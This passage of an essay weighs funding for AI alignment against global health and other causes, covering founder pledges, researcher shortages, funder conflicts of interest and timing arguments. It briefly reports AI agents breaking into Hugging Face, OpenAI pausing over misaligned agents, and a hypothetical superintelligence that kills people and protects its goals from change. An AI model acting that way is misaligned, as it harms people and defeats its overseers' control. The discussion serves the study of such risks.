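Much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, pledges worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at $37.8 billion. The pledges roughly tripled in value in a few months because the share price rose, and they could lose value just as quickly.

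Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) gives another widely quoted figure, at least $37 billion a year in extra giving, based on what Ransohoff calls "simple napkin math". This figure combines the wealth of Anthropic's founders with other AI fortunes, including the OpenAI non-profit foundation's stake in the company, so it overlaps with the pledges.

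| Money | Amount | Stage | Meant for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project | £27 million | Available, first 60 grants awarded | All of it |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety work in 2026 | Over $1 billion | Committed or about to be, partly for later years | An unstated part |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | Promised | No stated amount |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion at the listing valuation | Planned | No stated amount |
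| Extra giving from AI wealth | At least $37 billion a year | Projected | No stated amount |

Even the first two rows overstate what researchers have spent so far. Redwood Research's latest grant, for instance, will provide more than $70 million over two years.

Much of the money in the last three rows will probably go to other causes. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that the founders presented their pledges as an answer to inequality. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) explains that Anthropic intends to keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. The only possible use the company has named is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*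 (October 2026) that it would benefit from shares that Coefficient Giving owns.

A small share could still greatly increase the field's funding. If 5% (again an invented figure) of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to alignment, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

There are good reasons to doubt the $37 billion. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects a similar sum, about $40 billion a year, but his projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, doubts the numbers because earlier billionaires have a poor record of keeping their promises to give. Many Anthropic employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

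Donors are already changing what they do because they expect this money. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, reasoned that a dollar given this year is worth more if donations will rise sharply next year. Coefficient Giving similarly argues that organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use a large grant well.

### Why experienced people may be scarcer than money

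Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own growth is limited mainly by staff time. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety organisations, describes talent as the bottleneck and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

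Alignment is not short of young researchers. Training fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish their programmes in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But there are too few senior people to supervise new researchers, so organisations prefer to hire the rare candidates who can already work independently. They also struggle to find people who can run a growing organisation. The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker, consisting mostly of anecdotes and statements from funders.

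AI companies compete for the same experienced people. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026). Charles Jones, whose model of safety spending appeared above, was one of three economists who had recently left academic jobs for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A researcher who joins a company may do more good there, with access to its newest models, but can no longer check its work from outside.

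A simple model shows how such a shortage changes the value of a donation compared with a career. Suppose the field's output is

> *Q* = √(*M* × *L*)

where *M* is the money available each year and *L* is the number of suitable people. Money and people each do more good when there is more of the other. One extra dollar adds *Q*/(2*M*) to the output, and one extra person adds *Q*/(2*L*).

Coefficient Giving's commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the number of people grew 21% a year, it rose by nearly half over the same period. In the model, these changes roughly triple output. An extra dollar then does about half as much good as in 2024 and an extra person does twice as much, so an extra person is worth about four times as many dollars as before.

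The exact numbers depend on using a square root, which is an assumption made for convenience, and on treating one foundation's commitments as the field's yearly budget. The number of experienced people may also have grown more slowly than the whole workforce, which would make each of them even more valuable.

For most people, a well-paid job and regular donations may still do more good than a career in alignment. If someone turns down a place on a fellowship with hundreds of applicants, another person who is nearly as good will take it, so accepting the place adds only the difference between their work and their replacement's. But a senior researcher who can supervise five newcomers, or somebody who starts an organisation that wouldn't otherwise exist, is much harder to replace.

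Money can also buy some of the missing experience. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries. It approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute where the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. But grants on this scale can't produce ten years of experience in alignment research, and experts from other fields need time to learn which problems matter. So it is hard to see how the field could soon use anything like the $100 billion a year that Jones thinks is easy to justify.

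A donor can still find organisations that need money. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, because it wants to focus on its most important bets. Some groups also doubt that a funder with ties to the AI industry would ever support them.

### Can funders with AI shares support independent research?

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation to serve Anthropic's interests. A disappointed applicant's accusation proves little by itself, but the general worry is reasonable. Someone whose wealth depends on an AI company may be reluctant to fund research that could lower the company's share price, or a campaign to slow it down.

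The same worry applies to the people who check the companies' safety claims. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations to the kinds of non-profits that might do these reviews. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares could then still depend on donations from people who do. Having many such donors may not help much because, as *Possible Anthropic billionaires* points out, people who made their money at the same company will probably share a favourable view of it.

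Non-profits may also change their programmes without pressure from a donor. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that they tend to move their programmes "toward where the money is". She also notes that Anthropic will own its Public Benefit Fund outright, so the company will make the fund's decisions and choose how much to disclose.

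Tuna and Moskovitz tried to answer the objection by moving their Anthropic shares, worth about $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, so that any large profit would go to charity. This removes the motive of personal gain, but the vehicle will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. If that is right, a fall in share prices could cut the budgets of the people who investigate these companies, perhaps just after an accident has shown why they are needed.

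The other answer is to let somebody else choose the projects. OpenAI says its donation to the Alignment Project didn't influence the selection, which the AI Security Institute ran with outside experts. This is better protection, because OpenAI can't reward a friendly researcher or punish a critic. But OpenAI can decline to donate again, and some of the researchers may hope to work there.

Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, which took part in the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators published embarrassing details about OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that grantees can be tough on AI companies, because Tuna and Moskovitz own no part of OpenAI and the shares they moved are in its competitor, Anthropic. A harsh report on Anthropic by an organisation that depends on Coefficient Giving would be a much better test.

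The conflict of interest matters less for some kinds of work than for others. Mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who paid for it, although the funder still influences which problems researchers work on. An auditor's judgement that a model is safe enough to release is harder to check. A campaign for a pause may never start if every likely donor owns AI shares. Governments and donors without such shares can therefore do unusually valuable work with fairly small sums by funding audits and campaigns that other funders have reason to avoid.

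## What is given up when money and talent go to alignment?

A government that pays for audits of AI companies could buy vaccines with the same money, and a researcher who joins an alignment team gives up other work. Alignment competes with causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention, and with other AI problems, such as discrimination by algorithms. Success could also make AI more useful to dictators, because a system that reliably does what its owner wants will do so when the owner is a dictator.

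### The price of a life elsewhere

Global health is the easiest alternative to quantify. GiveWell (2021), a research group that looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar, estimated in its latest main update, in November 2025, that saving a life costs $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their infants, and $5,500 with malaria nets. At about $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives.

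About 8.2 billion people are alive today. To save as many of them in expectation, $1 billion of alignment work has to lower the chance of everyone dying by

> 200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.000024, or 0.0024 percentage points

That is about 1 in 41,000. How demanding this is depends on the size of the risk:

| Chance that misaligned AI kills everyone | Share of that risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
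| 10% | 1/4,100 |
| 5% | 1/2,050 |
| 1% | 1/410 |
| 0.1% | 1/41 |
| 0.001% | More than all of it |

If every billion dollars spent on alignment removed the same amount of risk, someone who believes the risk is 5% should find alignment a better use of money than malaria nets as long as removing all of the risk cost less than about $2 trillion. For someone who believes the risk is 1%, the limit is about $410 billion.

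In Jones's baseline, $1 billion lowers a 1% risk by about 1 in 10 million. That would save fewer than 1,000 people in expectation, so GiveWell's charities would do more than 200 times as much good with the same money. The US government could come close to justifying the spending, because it would break even if the risk fell by about 3 in 10 million. The government values an American life at roughly $10 million, while a donor can save a child abroad for $5,000. An alignment project can therefore be well worth funding for the US government but a poor choice for a donor who cares equally about everyone alive.

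The threshold of 0.0024 points is approximate. GiveWell bases its figures on past grants and warns that costs could rise quickly if its funding grew fast, because it funds the best opportunities first. In its example, the first $1 million of nets goes to the places with the most malaria and saves a life for every $5,000, but the next $2 million saves one for every $8,000. GiveWell (2026) planned to grant at least $500 million this year, so an extra $1 billion could triple its grants. At $8,000 per life, alignment work would have to lower the risk by only 0.0015 points.

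Counting years of life instead of lives raises the threshold. Malaria mostly kills young children, who lose nearly a whole lifetime, whereas extinction would kill people of all ages. Some people alive today will also die of other causes before any AI catastrophe. A longtermist would set the threshold far lower.

The same calculation works for careers. Suppose someone could take a job in finance and give $50,000 a year to GiveWell's charities, which would save about ten lives a year. If they become an alignment researcher instead, their work must lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 800 million each year to save as many lives in expectation. That is a tiny reduction, but one person's share of the progress in most research fields is also tiny.

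### How far to trust the two numbers

Randomised trials have compared child deaths in villages that got malaria nets with those in villages that didn't. GiveWell still has to judge how well such results carry over to another place and year. In March 2024 it made two grants for the same malaria medicine programme, and estimated the cost per life saved at $3,500 in the Nigerian state of Borno but $6,500 in Togo. It doesn't trust its models to detect a difference of a few hundred dollars. Partly for this reason, GiveWell (2017) also gives significant weight to a charity's track record and the strength of the evidence for its programme. It has begun to check on grants two or three years later.

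Nobody can run a trial to measure how much alignment work reduces the risk of extinction. To estimate what $1 billion of it would achieve, a donor has to guess how large the risk is, whether a method that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones, and whether the companies will use it. GiveWell's figure could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but an estimate for alignment could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the donor would not discover the mistake by checking on the grant three years later.

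Coefficient Giving faced a milder version of this problem when it decided how much to give to the charities GiveWell recommends. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how the two organisations estimated the value of a sample of each other's grants. For GiveWell's grants, their estimates differed by only 11% on average. But many of Coefficient Giving's own grants pay for policy work or research in which a few big successes have to make up for many failures. For those, Coefficient Giving's estimates were roughly three times GiveWell's. All of these grants were in global health and wellbeing, where people can at least measure deaths and incomes. The two organisations would probably disagree far more about alignment.

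Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both sets of researchers and adjusted its figures accordingly. It then set its 2026 funding for GiveWell at $175 million, an amount at which the last dollar should do about as much good there as in its own global health work. It expected this to be a little over a tenth of its giving.

Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, sees worldview diversification as a further reason to support GiveWell's safer grants. This means dividing money between causes that look best under different assumptions, so that one wrong assumption doesn't ruin everything. His co-author disagrees and thinks the comparison of returns already covers the benefits.

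The co-author's view is reasonable when two estimates are about equally reliable, but it leads to odd results for alignment. A funder who simply follows the expected value should move the next billion from nets to research as soon as the estimated risk reduction rises from 0.002 to 0.003 points, even though no one can tell those two values apart. Dividing the money seems wiser, although this doesn't settle how much each cause should get.

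So far, the growth in alignment funding hasn't visibly come at the expense of malaria funding. Coefficient Giving had promised GiveWell's charities an average of $100 million a year from 2023, and raised this to $175 million for the year in which its AI safety commitments were due to pass $1 billion. Its main funder's assets had grown by about half since the end of 2023. Both budgets can rise while those assets grow, but money spent on AI safety still can't be spent on GiveWell's charities.

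It can also be hard to tell which cause a donation helps. If a donor pays for an alignment project that Coefficient Giving would have supported anyway, Coefficient Giving can spend the money it saves on its next best option, which might be malaria nets. GiveWell calls this "funging" and sees it happen among the charities it recommends.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

Work on other global catastrophes also looks expensive next to malaria nets if only people now alive count. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost up to $400 billion, mostly for protection against pandemics. It would save lives worldwide at no more than $80,000 each, or $16,000 on their best guess of its effect. GiveWell's charities save lives for less, though they couldn't spend $400 billion at anything like today's cost per life.

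Pandemic defence has an advantage over alignment that doesn't depend on these figures. Better vaccines and ventilation also protect people from ordinary infections, so the money does some good even if nobody ever releases an engineered virus. The same measures would also help if an AI system, or a person using one, tried to kill people with a pathogen. Pandemic defence may be the strongest alternative for a donor who takes AI risk seriously but doubts that alignment research works.

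Nuclear weapons already exist, so nobody has to forecast whether they will be built. But a few governments control them, and it is hard for a donor to change what those governments do. Alignment researchers can at least work directly on the systems they worry about, or on weaker versions of them.

### Gloor and Vinding

Lukas Gloor and Magnus Vinding both want to reduce suffering as much as possible, but they disagree about whether AI deserves priority. Gloor wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which he updated until 2019. Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, goes through Gloor's essay point by point.

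Gloor thinks there is more than a 15% chance, even on very conservative assumptions, that machines will surpass human intelligence this century. They could improve their own design and might go from below human level to far above it in less than a year. Greater intelligence wouldn't give them better goals. Gloor imagines a superintelligence built only to minimise spam, which concludes that the safest method is to kill everyone who might send any.

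Such a system would also protect its goals from change, because a system with different goals would no longer work towards the present ones. Gloor sees this as a reason to act early, since whoever influences the first superintelligence's goals may influence everything that follows. Besides extinction, he worries that a superintelligence might spread through space and create huge numbers of minds that suffer, which he considers worse than a future in which everyone dies and the machines feel nothing.

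Vinding first objects to how Gloor uses the word "intelligence". Gloor defines it as the ability to achieve goals, but Vinding thinks he often means something narrower, the mental abilities of a single brain or computer. If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would be no faster and their power stations no more efficient. Much of what people can achieve depends on machines, materials and energy that billions of people produce together. Someone who overlooks this can too easily conclude that a computer that thinks better than we do will also be more powerful than we are.

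This leads them to disagree about how fast AI will advance. Gloor describes a hundred copies of the best AI researchers, running on computers so fast that they do years of work in days. Vinding replies that these copies would still have to wait for people to mine the materials and build the chips. Most machines that produce or use energy already reach 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so engineers can double it only once or twice more. Vinding expects machines to overtake people gradually, one task at a time, as they have done since they first beat humans at arithmetic.

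Gloor and Vinding also disagree about how much influence altruists can have. If one system takes over quickly and then keeps its goals, work on those goals could matter more than almost anything else. Vinding thinks it very unlikely that a single machine could become more powerful than all of human civilisation and its technology. If many people and systems shape the future together over a long time, improving the goals of a few early AI systems may have no lasting effect. Gloor sometimes makes the broader claim that people should focus on futures in which information technology dominates. Vinding answers that this hardly differs from telling them to try to improve the long-term future, which they could do in many other ways.

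Later events have weakened parts of Vinding's critique. He listed meaningful conversation and learning quickly from a few examples among the things computers still couldn't do. He also found it extremely hard to imagine another agent taking control of human technology. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took such control on a very small scale, through skill at hacking and without better machines of their own. But AI companies' huge spending on chips and data centres supports his view that progress in AI needs far more than clever ideas.

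Vinding's arguments are strongest against the idea of a sudden takeover, and Carlsmith's case for concern doesn't depend on one. But Vinding's arguments do weaken Gloor's reason for putting AI ahead of everything else. Vinding thinks altruists should do more research into what to prioritise, since they may not have thought of the best option yet. That is a good reason to fund some of this research, but a weaker reason to withhold money from alignment now, because a donor can't fund a cause that nobody has identified.

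### Harms that AI already causes

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that superintelligence gets far too much attention and money. The competing causes here are other problems with AI. AlgorithmWatch investigates discrimination by algorithms, the treatment of workers who train AI, and the effects of data centres on people living nearby. It has also found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation failed to protect regional candidates.

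Loi and colleagues object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because people who accept that ask how to align it and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. They also consider the usual probabilities misleading. Tossing a coin many times shows how often it lands on heads, but a survey about an unprecedented event only collects personal opinions. Multiplying those opinions by the number of future people produces a figure so large that human rights hardly count in comparison.

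Their objection to the probabilities applies to the break-even calculation above, but their objection to multiplying by future generations doesn't, because the calculation leaves those generations out. Still, a funder with a fixed budget has to divide it somehow, and refusing to estimate the risk may mean treating it as zero.

A stronger answer appeals to rights. If a government's algorithm wrongly denies somebody benefits, the government owes that person a remedy, however many lives the money could have saved elsewhere. Courts and regulators need funding for this reason, and nobody should judge that funding against malaria nets by cost per life saved. A private donor has no such duty to a particular person and can compare causes more freely.

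Loi and colleagues also describe another possible route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with threats to its survival. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but acknowledge that the claim of bias against such complicated risks needs empirical research. Their chain is as speculative as the ones they criticise, but it points to a real weakness in plans that rely on governments to restrain AI companies, because a government that can't enforce its existing laws will struggle to enforce new ones.

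Loi and colleagues suspect that companies like to discuss extinction because it doesn't threaten profits. Either AI stays under control and the companies make money, or everyone dies and money no longer matters. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are a partial counterexample, since it accepted significant costs to deal with misaligned agents. But it did so after an actual break-in with an identifiable victim, the kind of harm Loi and colleagues want people to concentrate on.

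That break-in is also hard to assign to either side of the argument. It was both a present harm and an alignment failure, and it raised ordinary accountability questions, such as who must report an incident and who may investigate it.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harms AI causes today. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* examines that editorial. Two political scientists in Zurich have tested the psychological part of the critics' claim.

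*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

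Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and in the February study they raised it slightly. People in the June study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

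In one result from the May study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 preregistered hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance. It didn't reappear in the larger June study, so it was probably a fluke.

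*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes says more cautiously, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified, because a participant can give high ratings to both extinction and job losses, but a foundation that gives $1 million to one cause has $1 million less for the others. The experiments also measured opinions after a few headlines, whereas critics fear the effect of years of coverage. And the participants were members of the public, who don't decide what a parliament debates or which projects a foundation supports.

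In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Her own organisation hadn't obviously lost funding. The Ford Foundation had awarded it a three-year grant of $1.33 million that August, after a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

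The evidence on political attention from that autumn is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, privacy, fraud and jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit, three of the four discussions of risks were about subjects related to extinction, and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. These examples are too few and too early to settle the question, and nobody knows how large the grants would have been without the extinction debate.

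Campaigners who worry about extinction may gain by talking about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, find that messages centred on extinction haven't mobilised people for long. Public concern does rise when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### A better tool for its owner

Alignment research may conflict more directly with efforts to prevent misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, start from the usual argument that a misaligned superintelligence might take power from humanity. If it could, an aligned one could do the same for its owner, and a small group in control of it could dominate everyone else.

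A would-be dictator gets little use out of a misaligned system, since it may abandon the dictator's plan or pursue its own. Solving alignment removes this obstacle. A system that faithfully helps its owner seize power counts as aligned under the definition used in most alignment research.

One reply is to align the system with everyone, not just its owner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that this would work in principle, because the system would then ignore no one's interests. They doubt that it would work in practice, because the same techniques can serve many goals. Companies train models on ratings of the models' answers, given by people or by another model. A government that took over a company could use the same methods to train models to obey it. The inventors of one such method admitted that the method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". A small amount of extra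 training can undo a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests.

Another reply is that developers could build a system that resists misuse, and a system more capable than any human should usually succeed. But many safety researchers want corrigible systems, which let people correct their goals. A system that accepts any correction would accept one from a thief or a dictator, and if it is built to reject bad corrections, it might reject a good one. Customers also won't want an assistant that often refuses their requests.

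Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this trade-off plausible but not proven. Some research may avoid it. For example, making a model's behaviour more stable when people try to trick it should make misuse harder without giving its owner a new way to control it. Their paper covers only a few techniques in a fast-changing field.

A donor choosing between alignment research and malaria nets should count any added risk of AI misuse against the research. Suppose (with invented figures) that a research programme lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 3%, but raises the chance of an equally bad catastrophe through misuse from 2% to 3%. The net benefit is then one percentage point, half of what a calculation about misalignment alone would show. If the chance of a misuse catastrophe rose to 5% instead, the programme would do more harm than good. Counting only lives lost would also leave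 out much of the damage if misuse led to a permanent dictatorship that killed few people.

Customers pay for models that follow instructions, so AI companies want to make their models controllable. Even if no charity funded alignment, the companies would probably develop many of the control techniques that also help a malicious owner. A donor can therefore avoid some of the trade-off by leaving that work to the companies and funding alignment research that also makes models harder to misuse.

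Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see governance as the better solution. External risk assessments before release, clear liability for damage and less competitive pressure between developers should all reduce both misalignment and misuse. Several of these measures would also serve AlgorithmWatch's aim of holding companies accountable for the harm they do now. Funding such measures means giving up less than funding a technique that only makes AI systems more obedient.

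## Is it too early to concentrate on alignment, or too late?

Some critics accept that misaligned AI could become a grave problem but think it is too early to concentrate on it. Money that a donor spends on alignment research this year won't be available in 2036, when researchers may know much more about the systems they need to make safe. Other critics fear that superintelligence is only two or three years away, which may be too little time for the research to succeed.

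### The case for waiting

A researcher who set out in early 2017 to make the most capable AI systems of 2026 safe would have had to guess what they would be like, because nobody had yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. She probably wouldn't have guessed that the models would write out their reasoning in ordinary language. OpenAI's monitoring now relies on reading that reasoning, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the written reasoning an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety in an interview with Wiblin (2026). A colleague who had spent those years on something else could have started with real models to study.

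Superintelligence may differ from today's models as much as today's models differ from the systems of 2017. If so, much current research will turn out to address the wrong design, and later researchers could do better work in less time. Early laws could have the same problem. Writing in the online journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm takes the lesson of two sceptics' work to be that any law governments pass now against catastrophes from future AI would "aim for the wrong targets and solve the wrong problems".

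Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the objection that it is too early when he joked in 2015 that worrying about evil superintelligent machines was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At the time, many experts saw no sign that human-level AI would arrive within 30 years. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), draws on an essay by Helen Toner to describe how timelines have shortened since then. Many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, which counted as a short timeline before ChatGPT. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years.

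Ng's comparison also worked because nobody was on the way to Mars, but companies are now seriously trying to build AI that improves itself, though they may fail. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to do this, and that Lilian Weng left a rival laboratory she had co-founded to lead similar work at OpenAI.

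So the objection that it is too early is now much weaker against work on AI agents, which already exist and have broken into real companies, but it still has some force against work on superintelligence.

### Ord's theory of timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which kinds of work people should do early and which they should leave for later. His reason for waiting is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. He calls this nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may learn afterwards that another risk was larger, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

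These doubts compound. Suppose, for illustration, that an early project has an even chance of meeting each of four independent conditions: it addresses the right danger, it takes the right approach, nobody else would have done it, and later tools won't make it trivial. Only one such project in sixteen would meet all four. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

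Other kinds of work are worth more the earlier they happen. One is setting a field's priorities, which Ord calls course-setting. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it in its second year prevents more wasted effort than correcting it in its twentieth. Another is improving the field itself, by training its members or making its organisations less likely to collapse, because the field then benefits for longer. A third is growing the field. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart.

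The remaining reason to start early is serial depth, the number of steps that people have to take one after another. If a theory of safe AI needs five results that each take two years, and each depends on the one before, it will take ten years whether the field has 50 people or 5,000. Ord was least certain about this factor. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he doubted that this outweighed the risk of working on the wrong problem.

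In a survey of 174 experts, the median respondent put a 50% chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the leading AI researchers among them said 2050. Because that left 25 to 35 years, Ord recommended in 2014 spending the next decade mainly on course-setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most of the specific research for later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the danger was credible or would attract mainstream academics.

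That decade is over, and Ord's median estimate for the arrival of AI that could take over the world is now 2038, twelve years away. Researchers can also experiment on models that show some of the behaviour they fear. By Ord's theory, the balance has therefore moved a long way towards direct research.

It is less clear whether people used the decade well. An editor recently reposted the essay, which first appeared through the Global Priorities Project, and asked whether altruists should have invested more in funding, influence and the size of their community. One reader answered that altruists had repeatedly drained talent and money from the things that made the movement grow. The current shortage of senior researchers who can supervise newcomers fits that complaint, since training one takes about a decade.

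### What one more year of work adds

The value of research now also depends on how much other research will happen before the deadline. Take the 600 technical safety researchers counted in September 2025 and let their number grow by 21% a year, the average rate of the preceding years. The total supply of work over *n* years is

> 600 × (1.21ⁿ − 1) / 0.21 researcher-years

| Years until the deadline | Total researcher-years | Share added by one extra researcher-year now |
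|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,200 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 12 | 25,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 20 | 126,000 | 1 in 126,000 |

With a deadline three years away, an extra year of work now is 57 times as large a share of the total as it is with a deadline twenty years away. Nearsightedness raises this ratio to several hundred if work done twenty years ahead is only a tenth as useful as work done at the end.

The calculation assumes steady growth, which would require more than 22,000 researchers in the twentieth year. It also assumes that every researcher is equally good and that all work counts if it is finished before the deadline. If AI systems do alignment research, human work done now would be an even smaller share of the long-run total. Starting with 750 researchers, the rough figure for September 2026, would raise all the totals by a quarter without changing the ratios.

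Nobody knows the deadline, so a donor has to average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is three years away and a 90% chance that it is twenty. About 86% of the expected share from an extra year of work then comes from the three-year case. This is a good argument for concentrating on short deadlines even if they are improbable, but adding a larger share to the total doesn't help if the total is still far too small. For example, if alignment takes 50,000 researcher-years and there is time for only 2,200, one more won't be enough.

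In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding writes that AI may come to dominate the world gradually, over decades or even centuries, and that people may have a better chance of success in that kind of future. He would put more into flexible resources, such as money and a larger movement, and into institutions and values that will affect how people use AI.

The field's growth illustrates his point. Someone who spends this year bringing one extra person into the field adds about two researcher-years by a deadline three years away. If the deadline is twenty years away and the recruit leads to further growth at the field's usual rate, the same effort adds about 173. The figure of two is optimistic, because a newcomer needs supervision and may produce little in two years. Recruitment therefore looks like a poor use of a senior researcher's time if superintelligence arrives in 2029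 and an excellent one if it arrives in 2046.

### How far away the deadline might be

Forecasters attach their dates to different events, so the dates below are only roughly comparable.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (early 2025) | AI equivalent to a new country of highly intelligent people | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Geoffrey Irving, Resolution (June 2026) | Full superintelligence | Roughly two to three years, though 10 to 20 is possible |
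| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, interviewer | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and that doubles the speed of scientific progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
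| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI that can do all remote work | Median 2045 |

Ord chose his event because he considers it the deadline for alignment. The other events may come before or after it. An AI system might learn to hack and deceive well enough to take power while it is still bad at accounting, or it might be able to do every office job but not defeat an army.

The ranges deserve more attention than the medians. Kokotajlo is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world very soon. The most likely year in his forecast is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the event he is forecasting will have happened by then, and a 10% chance that it is more than about 25 years away. In 2023, he, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs, and their ranges overlapped considerably. Since then, Kokotajlo has moved his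 dates later and Erdil has moved his earlier.

Ord concludes that everyone should plan for a broad range of dates, because so many well-informed people disagree and most of them are unsure themselves. He argues that governments can't wait for the experts to agree, because they probably won't until the event is imminent, when only crude emergency measures will be possible. Ministers also shouldn't pick whichever date is most convenient, just as a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't carry on as if it won't.

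This is a good reply to the objection that it is too early to concentrate on alignment, because by waiting, researchers will learn more about how AI systems work but may learn little about how much time they have left.

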